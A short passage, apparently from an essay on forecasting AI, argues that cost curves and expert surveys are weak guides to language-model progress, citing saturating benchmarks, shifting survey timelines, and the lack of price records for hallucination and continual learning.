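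Cost formulas may not carry over to language models. Researchers can test them only on technologies that stayed on sale long enough to leave a price record, which favours those that did well. Costs can also rise over time for large projects built one at a time, as they did for nuclear reactors in the United States and France. A curve also requires a unit of measurement that stays the same. Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and replacing them breaks the series. AA-Omniscience, the best available record for hallucination, switched to harder questions after less than a year.

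Expert judgement is no more reliable where there is no trend to extrapolate. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys taken a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years closer, to 2116. They note that rewording a question about the same event can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. They add that the field has few resolved forecasts to calibrate a method against.

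A forecaster can estimate the price of storing and rereading a client's history from decades of data on hardware prices. No comparable record exists for a model's tendency to guess. Continual learning also lacks one, as the electric car did before 1991, when the price curve for lithium-ion batteries began.
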